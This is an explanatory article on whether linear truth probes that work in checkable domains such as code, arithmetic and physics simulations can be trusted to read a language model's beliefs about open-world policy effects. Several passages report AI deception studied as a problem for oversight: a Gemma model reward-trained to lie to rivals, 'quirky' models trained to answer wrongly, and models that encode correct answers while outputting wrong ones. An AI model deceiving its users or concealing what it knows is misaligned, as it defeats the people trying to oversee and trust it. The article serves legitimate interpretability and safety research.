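# Does a probe that works where answers can be checked also work on beliefs about the open world?

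## What is a probe, and what does the argument from checkable domains claim?

In research on neural networks, a probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of an input from the numbers a network computes while processing it. The property might be whether a word is a verb or whether a picture contains a lion. Many researchers have built probes for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to predict whether a statement is true.

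Truth probes are easy to test in domains such as arithmetic, programming and physics, where a calculation, a test run or a simulator can check each answer. Some people hope to use them where answers can't be checked, for instance to find out what a model expects a new policy to cause, regardless of what the model says when asked. They would then have to treat a probe's accuracy in arithmetic as evidence of its accuracy about policy. That inference requires several assumptions, each of which could be false even if the others hold.

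### Activations and linear probes

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a list of numbers, which it revises at each of a series of layers. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. To probe a whole sentence, researchers usually take the activation at its last token, often the full stop, because at that point the model can use everything that came before.

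The name "linear probe" comes from Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), a paper on image-recognition networks. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers because they measure the network in many places at once without changing it.

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation h by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant b, and squeezes the total into the range between 0 and 1:

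p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is the list of weights and p is the probability that the probe assigns to "true". Suppose an activation had three numbers instead of 4,096, say h = (1, 0.5, 2), and the probe had weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and constant b = −1. The weighted sum is 2 − 0.5 + 1 = 2.5. Adding the constant gives 1.5, so p = σ(1.5), which is about 0.82.

To train the probe, a researcher runs a few thousand labelled statements through the model, saves the activations, and searches for the w and b that give true statements a high p and false ones a low p. The usual penalty is −log p for a true statement and −log(1 − p) for a false one, which is large when the probe is confidently wrong. The search is easy because the problem is convex, as Alain and Bengio point out, so it can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Training changes only w and b and leaves the model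 as it was.

Geometrically, w is an arrow in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Moving an activation along the arrow raises p, and moving it at right angles leaves p unchanged. When true and false statements separate along such an arrow, researchers call the arrow's direction a truth direction.

### Testing a probe

A probe with 4,097 adjustable numbers can usually fit a thousand statements perfectly, even if the labels are random. Its score on the training statements is therefore worthless as evidence, so researchers test it on statements held out of training. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, describes a further control from Hewitt and Liang, in which researchers train a second probe on randomised labels and subtract its score from the real probe's. Linear probes tend to do well on this measure, while more complex probes tend to do worse, which suggests that the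 complex ones memorise.

Most of the work on truth probes reports AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. For example, three true statements might score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three false ones 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine true–false pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. An AUROC near 0 means that the false statement scores higher in almost every pair.

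AUROC measures only ranking. Halving all six scores leaves it at 0.89, but a user who treats 0.5 as the dividing line would now call every statement false. A high AUROC therefore doesn't show that the probe is calibrated, meaning that a score of 0.8 deserves 80 percent confidence.

Testing on held-out statements also has a limit, because they usually come from the same source as the training statements. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on sentences of the form "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B onward, these probes separated true from false almost perfectly on new sentences of the same form. On negated sentences ("The city of Paris is not in Australia"), the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning that they scored false sentences as more likely to be true than true ones. A probe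 would produce that pattern if it detected whether the city and the country belong together and ignored the "not". The problem went away in the middle layers, but testing the layer-4 probe on affirmative sentences alone would not have revealed it.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

In AI safety, a standard formulation of the problem of reading a model's beliefs from its activations comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge*. In it, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to learn what a model knows when people can neither trust its output nor check it. Their example is an AI that guards a diamond. A predictor network takes in camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The system then carries out the sequence whose predicted footage looks best to people. Some sequences replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage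 still looks fine. The predictor forecast that footage correctly, which it could hardly have done without information about the tampering somewhere in its computation. The problem is how to extract that information.

According to EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the most common way to find out what a model thinks is some variation on asking it. This works only to the extent that the model answers honestly, and *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of probes in conversation, cites earlier evidence that a model may encode the correct answer while generating a wrong one.

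Christiano and colleagues consider a "reporter", an added component that answers questions using the predictor's internal computation. The idea is to train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it stays honest in situations where they are not. It may not, because a reporter that merely predicts what a human observer would say does equally well on the simple situations. A linear probe is about the simplest possible reporter.

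Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, studied the problem by using probes on models they had trained to give wrong answers in certain contexts. Their conclusion makes a modest version of the inference at issue here. They suggest that one could train a probe for security holes on code where people are confident of the answer, and that it might still work on harder code from a model that has learned to write insecure programs. This inference stays within programming, where even a hard program either has a hole or doesn't, and a good enough expert could find out which.

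### Ways for a claim to be uncheckable

Claims about policy are often uncheckable for other reasons. Imagine a city that plans to charge drivers for entering the centre.

The city's traffic simulation may contain a serious error somewhere in 50,000 lines of code. A correct answer exists, and the only obstacle is that the available judges aren't good enough to find it. Researchers can imitate this situation by taking training labels from non-experts or easy examples, then grading the result against expert answers they held back.

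No expert can look up today whether traffic in the centre will fall by a tenth within a year, but the city can find out by waiting a year and counting the traffic.

The effect of the charge is the traffic with the charge minus the traffic without it, and the city will only ever observe one of the two. Analysts can estimate the other from comparable cities, but an estimate is a weaker check than a test run of a program. Christiano and colleagues are unsure whether it is reasonable at all to ask a model what would happen under alternative actions. They hope it is, on the grounds that any system that plans far ahead must consider alternatives at least implicitly.

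Two people can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the charge is fair, because they have no common standard of truth to appeal to. Christiano and colleagues exclude such questions, including "How good are the consequences of action A?", from what they call narrow elicitation. Questions that look factual can have the same problem. They imagine an AI that explains influenza by viruses and overseers who explain it by miasma, or bad air. If the overseers ask whether there was miasma at a party, it is unclear what the AI should answer.

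Ordinary questions about consequences combine several of these difficulties. "Will the charge reduce childhood asthma?" concerns the future and implies a comparison with a city that never introduced the charge. A hard question about a fixed program usually has only the first difficulty, a shortage of competent judges. Success on hard code therefore shows that a probe can handle that difficulty, but policy questions add others.

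### The argument, premise by premise

Laid out in full, the argument from checkable domains to the open world runs like this:

1. The probe tracks truth in checkable domains.
2. It does so by reading the model's own belief.
3. The model stores its beliefs about real-world consequences in the same readable form.
4. The tested domains are a fair sample of the intended use.

Therefore people can trust the probe's readings about real-world consequences too.

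Premise 1 has the most direct support. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of how such models work, describes a classifier by Bürger and colleagues that used layer 12 of Llama-3-8B to label 94 percent of test statements correctly, all of them unambiguously true or false. That result needs a baseline, because a classifier may be able to tell whether a sentence is true from its wording alone. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a paper on baselines for probing, reports that classifiers trained only on the words did little better than chance on most truth datasets. In one test, with training statements about cities and test statements that were negated claims about Spanish–English translation, the words alone gave an accuracy of 0.50. The published probes of Marks and Tegmark reached 0.96 and 0.99 on two sizes of the Llama 2 model, so they must have picked up something beyond surface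 wording.

Premise 2 concerns what the probes picked up, and a high score does not settle that. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows why with a small game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit always matches the answer the task calls for, so if a truth probe is fitted only on those conversations, the labels cannot determine which of the two it learns to detect. In conversations with rivals, the two differ. On a Gemma-2-9B model that reward training had taught to lie to every rival, the ally-fitted probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth was available in them, but the first probe had learned to detect something else.

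Jayabahu does not describe even the perfect probe as reading beliefs, because the bit is in the prompt and the probe may be detecting a copy of it that the model carries along. Belinkov makes the general point that a probe shows a correlation between activations and a property, but not whether the model uses the information. Using the information seems to be part of what people mean when they say that a model believes something. Christiano and colleagues decline to define knowledge formally, but two of their informal criteria help here. The first is that some feature of the model's computation reliably correlates with the fact in question, and the second is that the model performs better because of that correlation. "Belief" in premise 2 needs to mean at least that much, but it need not imply anything about consciousness.

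Premise 3 concerns how the model stores things, and "the same form" is a strong condition because a probe has one fixed list of weights for one layer. If the model represented its expectations about traffic along a different direction, or only at a later layer, the probe would miss them. Such differences occur even between checkable domains. In experiments by Poulis and colleagues, truth became readable in early to middle layers for simple facts about cities and in much later layers for arithmetic.

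The model must also have a belief for the probe to read. It may never have worked out what a congestion charge does to bus ridership, but the probe will still output a number between 0 and 1. Evidence that models represent the present state of the world doesn't show that they have beliefs about what a policy would do. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) define a world model as a simple map from a network's activations to a simplified state of the world. They deliberately leave the effects of actions, which are the subject of policy questions, for later work.

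Premise 4 is about the evidence. A test score estimates how well the probe does on the population from which the test statements came. Premise 3 could be true and premise 4 still false if, for example, the tests used one-line statements with clear answers and the user feeds in a forty-page plan. Nobody can fix this just by testing the probe on its intended use. Mallen and colleagues explain that experiments in domains where human experts struggle are impractical, because there would be no ground truth against which to measure progress. Researchers choose test domains where they can check the answers, and checkable questions may well differ from others in ways that affect how well a probe works.

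The argument depends mostly on premises 2 and 3, which are also harder to test than premise 1. Plain induction could replace them if the tested questions resembled the intended ones in every respect that affects the score, and then it wouldn't matter how the probe works. But the intended questions have no answer key, so nobody can confirm the resemblance by looking at results. The argument therefore has to rely on claims about mechanism. If a probe reads beliefs, and the model keeps all its beliefs in one format, that is a reason to expect the probe to work on topics where no one can grade it.

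### Fidelity and accuracy

"Trust the reading" can mean two things. A reading has fidelity if the model holds the belief that the probe reports, and accuracy if the reported belief is true. If the four premises hold, they support fidelity. Accuracy also requires a fifth premise, that the model is competent, meaning that its beliefs about the topic are mostly right.

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the fifth premise. For yes-or-no questions, let f be the share of cases in which the probe reads the model's belief correctly, and c the share in which that belief is true. If the probe's misreadings have nothing to do with the model's mistakes, the reading is true in a share

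f × c + (1 − f) × (1 − c)

of cases. The second term covers the lucky ones, where the probe misreads a false belief and so lands on the truth. Take a probe with f = 0.95. On school arithmetic, where the model might be right 98 percent of the time, its readings are true in about 93 percent of cases. On the effects of traffic policy the model might be right 60 percent of the time, and the figure drops to 59 percent. (Both values of c are invented for illustration.) The probe itself has not got any worse.

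A probe's accuracy in an easy domain is poor evidence of its fidelity. If the model is right 98 times in 100, its belief differs from the truth in only two cases, so a probe that tracks the model's belief will score nearly the same as one that tracks the truth.

Work on eliciting latent knowledge assumes that the model is competent, which is reasonable for its purposes. Mallen and colleagues explicitly assume that the AI is knowledgeable and that its behaviour is untrusted. Christiano and colleagues accept that an honest reporter will answer wrongly wherever the model itself is fooled. Someone who wants to know whether an AI system expects its own plan to disable a camera mainly needs a faithful report, because the expectation is alarming even if it is mistaken. The city's transport department, by contrast, wants to know what traffic will do, and reporting a bad forecast faithfully does not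 make it more accurate. Such reports might still be useful to the department. Mallen and colleagues observe that a method no more accurate than existing sources can help, provided that its errors do not coincide with theirs.

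## How well do probes work in code, mathematics and physics?

Code and physics are good places to test the argument's premise that probes track truth in checkable domains, because a computer can produce the labels. A test suite lists inputs and the outputs a correct program should return, so a researcher can label ten thousand programs by running them against their test suites, without relying on anyone's judgement. If the model may have seen some of the cases during training, the researcher can often generate new ones.

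We can also use a simulator to answer "what if" questions. For example, we can run a pendulum twice from the same position, once with a push and once without, and the difference between the runs is the effect of the push. We can't measure the effect of the city's congestion charge this way, because we can't rerun the same period without the charge.

Much of this work builds on studies of board games. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues found a representation of the board inside a model trained on transcripts of Othello games, and Nanda and colleagues then recovered the board with a linear probe. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) cites these results and Karvonen's later work on chess as a reason to look for similar representations in models that write code.

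### Predicting whether code will pass

In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) gave 444 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of algorithmic programming problems, to a small open model, Qwen3-4B. The model had one attempt at each task and passed 40 percent. Di Cicco trained a linear probe to predict whether each attempt would pass, using the activation at the last token of the task description, before the model had written anything. The probe's AUROC averaged 0.881 across 50 random splits of the tasks into training and test sets.

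The probe might have scored well by detecting prompt length, which alone predicted success with an AUROC of 0.657. To test this, Di Cicco fitted a straight line relating each of the 2,560 numbers in the activation to prompt length, then subtracted the line's prediction. A probe trained on the remainder still scored 0.842. More flexible models that predicted success from prompt length did no better than 0.657, so length explains only a small part of the result.

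The probe is applied before the model has written any code, when the activation depends only on the task description. It therefore predicts whether this model will succeed at this task, although Di Cicco describes it as decoding the correctness of code. A good estimate of the task's difficulty would be enough to make that prediction. The 444 tasks range from easy to hard, and Di Cicco controlled for length but not for difficulty.

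Silva and colleagues studied programs that already exist and keep changing. A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop: it reads files, edits them, runs tests and tries again, often for dozens of steps. Silva and colleagues recorded 22,714 runs by two open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Laguna-XS.2, on 1,231 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, two benchmarks built from real software projects. They saved and tested the program after every edit. They then trained linear probes to predict four things about the current program:

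- whether it parses or compiles
- whether it passes the whole test suite
- whether it fails fewer tests than at the start
- whether it fails a test that it used to pass

Probes that predicted whether a program passed the whole test suite reached an AUROC of 0.83 with Qwen3.6 and roughly 0.1 lower with Laguna. Probes trained on randomly shuffled labels scored 0.50. The parsing probe had an AUROC below 0.60 on SWE-Bench Verified, where more than 92 percent of the programs parsed, leaving few failures to learn from.

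Silva and colleagues also tested each benchmark's probes on the other benchmark without retraining. The probes for the whole suite and for fewer failing tests scored between 0.63 and 0.78, compared with 0.71 to 0.84 on the benchmark they were trained on. This drop is modest, but the benchmarks are similar, since both consist of repair work on real projects and were run with the same agent software. The parsing probe fell to near chance in both directions.

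It is less clear what these probes detect. Silva and colleagues kept all runs of a task on the same side of the split, which stops a probe from memorising tasks, and the shuffled labels show that the probe isn't just fitting noise. But each task in these benchmarks starts with a program that fails some of its tests, and the training data include text the agent generates before its first edit. A probe could therefore score above chance by detecting only whether the agent has edited anything yet. The agent also runs tests as it works, so the text it has just read may contain the outcome.

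Silva and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether the program would pass its tests some number of steps later. With Laguna, the AUROC on SWE-Bench Pro fell from about 0.82 for the current program to about 0.65 for the program 25 steps ahead, then levelled off near 0.60. They interpret this as a sign that the agent anticipates programs it has not yet written. Here too, part of the signal could come from task difficulty instead, since an easy task is still easy 50 steps later.

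### Changing the kind of code

In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026), Campos, Klassert and Ulges measured what happens when the test code differs from the training code. They used two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote ten candidate programs for every problem, then read each of its own programs and answered Yes or No to whether it was correct. The probe read the activation at the last token before that answer.

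Campos and colleagues trained one probe for program correctness, meaning that the program passes its tests, and another for verdict correctness, meaning that the model's Yes or No agrees with the tests. If the model rejects a broken program, for example, its verdict is correct even though the program is not. The models' verdicts on their own programs had a balanced accuracy of 57 to 74 percent, where guessing gives 50, so the verdict probe had many errors to detect.

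The probe was tested under two kinds of change between training and test data. In the benchmark shift, which used only Python, it was trained on LiveCodeBench and tested on BigCodeBench, a set of practical tasks that call software libraries, or the other way round. In the language shift, it was trained on LiveCodeBench problems in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and tested on LiveCodeBench problems in another. No problem appeared in both training and testing, even in translation.

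The table gives the AUROC of probes trained on LiveCodeBench. The last two columns are needed to interpret the fall in AUROC. One shows how well a probe trained on BigCodeBench does on that benchmark, and the other shows how well the model's own confidence in its answer does without a probe.

| Model and target | Tested on LiveCodeBench | Tested on BigCodeBench | Probe trained on BigCodeBench | Model's confidence on BigCodeBench |
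|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, verdict | 0.699 | 0.480 | 0.639 | 0.552 |
| Qwen3-Coder, program | 0.844 | 0.656 | 0.688 | 0.650 |
| gpt-oss, verdict | 0.829 | 0.478 | 0.507 | 0.598 |
| gpt-oss, program | 0.793 | 0.575 | 0.649 | 0.648 |

When tested on BigCodeBench, the probe for Qwen3-Coder's verdicts drops from 0.699 to 0.480, which is no better than guessing. Verdicts are also harder to predict on this benchmark, since even a probe trained there reaches only 0.639. About 0.06 of the drop is therefore associated with the harder benchmark, and the other 0.16 comes from using a probe trained elsewhere.

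Program-correctness probes carry over from LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench much better than verdict-correctness probes do. Their score drops nearly as much, from 0.844 to 0.656, but a probe trained on BigCodeBench itself scores only 0.688, so most of the drop is due to BigCodeBench being harder for probes. The loss from transfer is larger in the opposite direction, where a probe trained on BigCodeBench scores 0.697 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 0.844 for one trained on LiveCodeBench.

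The last column shows that the probe rarely beats the model's own confidence on a new benchmark, so probing a model may reveal no more than asking it would. After the move to BigCodeBench, the probe beats the model's confidence in one row out of four, by 0.006. After the move from BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench, it loses in all four. For program correctness in Qwen3-Coder, for example, the probe scores 0.697 and the model's stated probability of "Yes" scores 0.815. However, these models had no particular reason to misreport. If a model were trying to mislead its user, its confidence would be a poor substitute for a probe.

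Verdict probes transferred better across programming languages than across benchmarks. When the language changed, average AUROC fell from 0.761 to 0.668 for Qwen3-Coder and from 0.774 to 0.668 for gpt-oss. Both averages remained above the AUROC of the models' own confidence. The drop varied considerably between language pairs. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe trained on C++ fell from 0.874 on C++ to 0.636 on Python, while one trained on Java scored 0.740 on Java and 0.739 on C++.

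When the language changed, the probe's score for program correctness fell from 0.878 to 0.790 on Qwen3-Coder and from 0.859 to 0.693 on gpt-oss. The probe then scored 0.035 higher than confidence on Qwen3-Coder, a difference that was not statistically significant, and matched confidence on gpt-oss.

### Pooled and within-problem AUROC

All the scores so far compare programs written for different problems. Suppose a model writes ten programs for an easy problem, of which nine pass, and ten for a hard problem, of which one passes. Suppose also that a probe detects only whether a problem is easy, and gives every program for the easy problem a score of 0.9 and every program for the hard one a score of 0.1.

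Ten passing and ten failing programs form 100 pairs of one passing and one failing program. In 81 pairs, the passing program is for the easy problem and the failing program is for the hard one, and the probe ranks them correctly. In 18 pairs, both programs are for the same problem and have the same score. Each of these ties counts as half a correct ranking, for a total of 9. The probe ranks the remaining pair incorrectly. The AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90.

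This is called pooled AUROC, because it puts the programs from all problems into one pool. Within-problem AUROC uses only pairs of programs that attempt the same problem. The imaginary probe has a within-problem AUROC of 0.5, so it would not help in choosing which of ten programs for the same problem to run.

When the programming language changed, Campos and colleagues' methods for predicting program correctness had pooled AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.81, but within-problem AUROCs of only 0.58 to 0.64. Most of the methods' apparent ability to tell correct programs from incorrect ones came from identifying which problems the model tends to solve.

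They also tested this directly by reading the activation before the model had written any code, as Di Cicco had done. For Qwen3-Coder, with no change of language, this probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.891. A probe that read the activation after the model had processed the finished program scored 0.886, so access to the program did not improve the pooled score. Within problems, the early probe scored 0.514, close to the 0.5 expected from a probe that reads the same problem statement for every candidate.

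This makes Di Cicco's 0.842 hard to interpret. With only one attempt per task, every comparison is between different tasks, so a within-problem score can't be calculated. The result is good evidence that the model's activations contain an estimate of whether it can solve a task, or something closely related, but it isn't evidence that they contain a judgement on a particular piece of code.

The results for gpt-oss are more encouraging, at least within one programming language. A probe that read the model's activations as it judged a finished program had a within-problem AUROC of 0.772, compared with 0.524 for a probe that read only the problem statement. The first probe had therefore found a signal about the code itself. Much of that signal did not carry over to another programming language, where the within-problem score fell to 0.609.

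How much this matters depends on what the probe is used for. A software team that can test only some of its code may find it useful to know which problems are likely to cause trouble, and pooled AUROC is a reasonable measure for that purpose. Campos and colleagues recommend probes for this kind of triage. But knowing that traffic policy is difficult would not help an official choose between three versions of a congestion charge, because all three address the same problem.

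### Looking for a more stable signal

One response to poor transfer is to look for the part of the activation that the model uses to reach its verdict, in the hope that it will be more stable than what an ordinary probe finds. Campos and colleagues tried this using distributed alignment search. They ran the model on two programs, copied part of the activation from the first run into the second, and checked whether the model now gave the second program the verdict it had given the first. By adjusting which part they copied, they found six directions at each layer that carried the verdict across well. They then trained a probe on only those six directions.

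When the programming language changed, the restricted probe scored 0.728 on Qwen3-Coder's verdicts and the ordinary probe scored 0.668. Probes restricted to six random directions did much worse, so the advantage came from the choice of directions, not just from having fewer parameters to fit. But the restricted probe scored only 0.485 when it was moved from LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench. It also had no advantage in predicting program correctness, and no significant advantage for gpt-oss.

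At some layers of gpt-oss, copying the six directions produced the intended verdict more than 90 percent of the time, but a probe on those directions did no better across languages than a probe on random ones. The directions controlled which answer the model gave but contained little transferable information about whether it was right, so causal evidence alone does not show that a probe will transfer.

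Comparing the model's several attempts at a problem was not a reliable alternative either. This method needs no labels, so it does not depend on a training set. When Campos and colleagues used it to predict which problems the model would solve, it was close to chance for Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench and for gpt-oss on BigCodeBench.

### Mathematics and arithmetic

Models usually write out their reasoning on mathematical problems, so researchers can choose when to probe them. According to Silva et al., both Zhang et al. and Afzal et al. (2025) decoded partway through a model's reasoning whether its final answer would be correct. David (2025) tracked how this signal becomes clearer as the reasoning proceeds. Cencerrado et al. (2025) predicted accuracy from the question alone.

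Predicting success from the question raises the same doubt as Di Cicco's experiment. A probe that works before the model has taken any steps cannot be detecting mistakes in them. A reading taken halfway through could reflect a mistake the model has just made or the difficulty that was apparent at the start. The natural way to tell these apart would be to have the model attempt each problem several times and compare right and wrong attempts at the same problem.

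A probe can also predict the answer itself, rather than whether the model will get it right. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Brewing into Resolution* with 24,300 short Python programs, some of them simple chains of arithmetic. They ran every program to find its answer, which was always a single digit. At each layer of the model, a linear probe chose among the ten digits and a "none of these" option.

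Chen and colleagues then tested whether the model could use the same activation. They copied it into a new prompt that contained the question but not the program, and ran the remaining layers. If the model produced the correct digit, the activation must have carried the answer in a form those layers could use.

In their main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the probe found the correct digit an average of 10.7 layers, or about 38 percent of the model's depth, before the activation passed this second test. Across those layers, the probe could read an answer that the model's later layers could not yet turn into output without seeing the program again. Sixteen models showed a similar gap, of between 24 and 42 percent of their depth.

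The arithmetic programs show that a model can reach a usable correct answer and still output a wrong one. This happened on 25.4 percent of programs with two arithmetic steps and 47.5 percent of those with four. The share on which the model reached a usable correct answer and also output it fell from 42.6 to 12.6 percent. Some of the correct answers it reached could be luck, because the test counts the first layer at which the right digit appears and there are only ten digits. But the main findings held when Chen and colleagues required the digit to appear at two or three layers in a row.

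Putting the earlier activation back in at a later layer restored the correct answer in 47.8 percent of the cases where the model had reached it and then lost it, averaged across all six types of program. So on these problems, a model that gives a wrong answer does sometimes contain the correct one, which is the situation that people who want to use probes have in mind. The problems are tiny, though, and the probe only had to pick one digit out of ten.

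### Physics: predicting orbits without Newton's law

In the physics experiments, researchers train models from scratch on simulated data, so they know both the laws that produced the data and everything the model has seen. The models are not chatbots, and the probes usually read a physical quantity such as force or speed.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of network that underlies most language models, on ten million sequences of simulated planetary orbits, each from a different solar system. The model received the positions of the planets and their sun at regular intervals and learned to predict the next position. On solar systems it had never seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the true values (R² > 0.9999).

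The simulator used Newton's law of gravitation, according to which the force between a planet and its sun is

F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the model had learned this law, it should find force easy to predict. Vafa and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it, meaning that they continued its training on a small amount of new data, to output forces instead of positions. They then used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law implied by its answers.

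Vafa and colleagues did this on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The method could find the right law, since it recovered Newton's formula for every sample when they applied it to a comparison model that was given the true masses, velocities and relative positions.

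But a model can predict orbits without Newton's law. In the 17th century Johannes Kepler predicted the paths of planets from geometric regularities, such as their elliptical orbits, without knowing about gravitational force. Vafa and colleagues conclude that their model relied on similar shortcuts and extrapolated from different ones depending on the data.

### The dispute over the orbit experiment

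Fine-tuning changes the model, so it might destroy the knowledge that Vafa and colleagues were looking for. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that it did. They repeated the orbit experiment without changing the model, and trained a linear probe on one of its deeper layers to predict force. They tested the probe on 50 sets of orbits with conditions outside the training range.

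The probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw positions, so the network had evidently made force easier to read. For the fine-tuned model, the correlation was only 0.05. Internò and colleagues traced the drop to the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. With so little variety in the data, the model's deeper layers lost some of their information about speed and distance.

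This makes a failed fine-tuning test weaker evidence that a model lacks knowledge, but it doesn't establish that the model had learned Newton's law. The probe was off by 24.5 percent on average, and the formula that best described its output was 1/r² plus a leftover term, without the product of the two masses. A demanding baseline would be to probe a network of the same design with random weights, because any rich non-linear transformation of the positions might make force easier to read than from the positions themselves.

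The two results are also compatible. The activations may contain enough information to estimate force even if the model relies on something else when it learns a new task. Vafa and colleagues point out that a standard probe cannot show whether this is the case. If several descriptions of the same situation can be read from the activations, a successful probe for one of them doesn't show which one the model is using.

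Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in Othello. Models trained on game transcripts nearly always proposed legal moves. But when such a model was fine-tuned to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong while still getting the set of legal moves right. Two different boards can allow the same moves, and training a model only to predict the next move does little to make it distinguish them. Despite any success probes have had on board games, a model may represent only as much of the world as its training task requires.

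### Controls in fluid simulations

Internò and colleagues also tried their probe on three astrophysical fluid simulations: a turbulent layer of gas, the outer envelope of a red supergiant star, and a supernova. The networks had learned to predict the next state of the fluid, and the probe estimated the fluid's total internal energy under new conditions. The correlation was 0.83 for the best network on the turbulent layer and 0.91 for the best on the red supergiant. For the supernova, no network got much above 0.2, and all of them also predicted the fluid poorly.

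The linear probe's failure on the supernova is evidence that the method isn't too lenient. The probe predicted energy with an average error of 140 percent, compared with 18 percent for a network that Internò and colleagues fine-tuned on the supernova. Anyone who had seen only the fine-tuned result would have credited the original network with knowledge it gained during fine-tuning.

The probe's success on the turbulent layer did not require the network to learn much physics. In that simulation, internal energy is 1.5 times the pressure, summed over the whole area, and pressure is one of the network's four inputs. Symbolic regression found a factor of 1.48 in the probe's output, which shows that the activations preserved pressure accurately.

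Internò and colleagues included a linear probe on the raw input, which reached a correlation of only 0.32. But this baseline had separate weights for every location in the input, while their main probe used the same weights at every location and added up the results. This difference may explain much of the gap. A raw-input baseline with the same structure as the main probe would be a fairer comparison.

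### Reading the present and predicting the effect of an action

Policy questions are about what an action will cause, so the most relevant physical models are those that take actions as input. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) studied three of them: DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM. Each converts its observations into an internal state and predicts how a given action will change that state. The tasks were deliberately simple, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart.

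Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider first used small non-linear networks as probes to read the physical state from the model's internal state. These probes are more flexible than linear ones. In most conditions, the probes' error for positions was at most 7 percent of the error of a probe trained on shuffled values. For velocities, it was between 3 and 22 percent.

Each model then received a starting point and a sequence of actions, and predicted the results step by step without further observations. On the cart task, all three models that worked from camera images drifted from the true path within 30 steps. TD-MPC2's predictions ten steps ahead accounted for 97 percent of the variation in its later internal states when it received exact positions and velocities, but only 30 percent when it received images. It could still balance the pole, because doing a task well does not require accurate long-range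 predictions.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also constructed a case in which a probe cannot detect the failure. They took a perfect representation of the cart and pole and added random errors to the predicted effects of actions. As the errors grew, the controller that relied on those predictions did steadily worse, but the probes still read the current state perfectly, with an R² of 1.

The probes in these experiments did what they were trained to do. But checking how accurately a probe read the pole's current angle could not have shown how well the model predicted the effect of a push on the pole.

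### How strong is the first premise?

The evidence supports a narrow version of premise 1. When the training and test cases come from the same source, linear probes usually predict success at coding tasks much better than chance, and they can estimate some physical quantities with high correlation to the true values. Prompt length, noise and the information in the raw inputs are unlikely to explain all of these results.

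The argument needs a probe that tracks truth across a whole domain, but "code" is too broad a domain for that. A probe trained to predict when Qwen3-Coder's judgement of contest problems was correct was useless on library-based tasks in the same programming language. Where performance did carry over, much of it came from recognising hard problems. This weakens Premise 1 even for two sets of Python exercises, which involve none of the difficulties peculiar to policy.

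Campos and colleagues suggest that a few labels from the new setting might be enough to adapt a probe to it. This is practical in programming, where a developer can always get labels by running tests on the new kind of code, but there are no such tests for policy questions.

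## Does a probe trained on easy questions work on hard ones?

Without labels for policy questions, a probe trained on questions people can answer would have to work on questions they can't. Researchers imitate this by training probes on easy questions and testing them on hard ones.

Training a probe on easy questions and testing it on hard ones is the closest stand-in available for testing it on beliefs about the open world, because in both cases people can't reliably label the questions the probe is applied to. The training set contains questions people can label with confidence, and the test set contains questions they would often get wrong. Moving a probe from Python to Java doesn't create this difference, since people could have labelled the programs in either language. The researcher has the answers to the hard questions but uses them only to grade the probe.

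Training a probe on easy questions and testing it on hard ones imitates only one of the obstacles that policy questions present, the shortage of competent judges. Failure on the hard questions would therefore be a bad sign for policy questions, but a probe that succeeded could still fail on policy questions because of the other obstacles.

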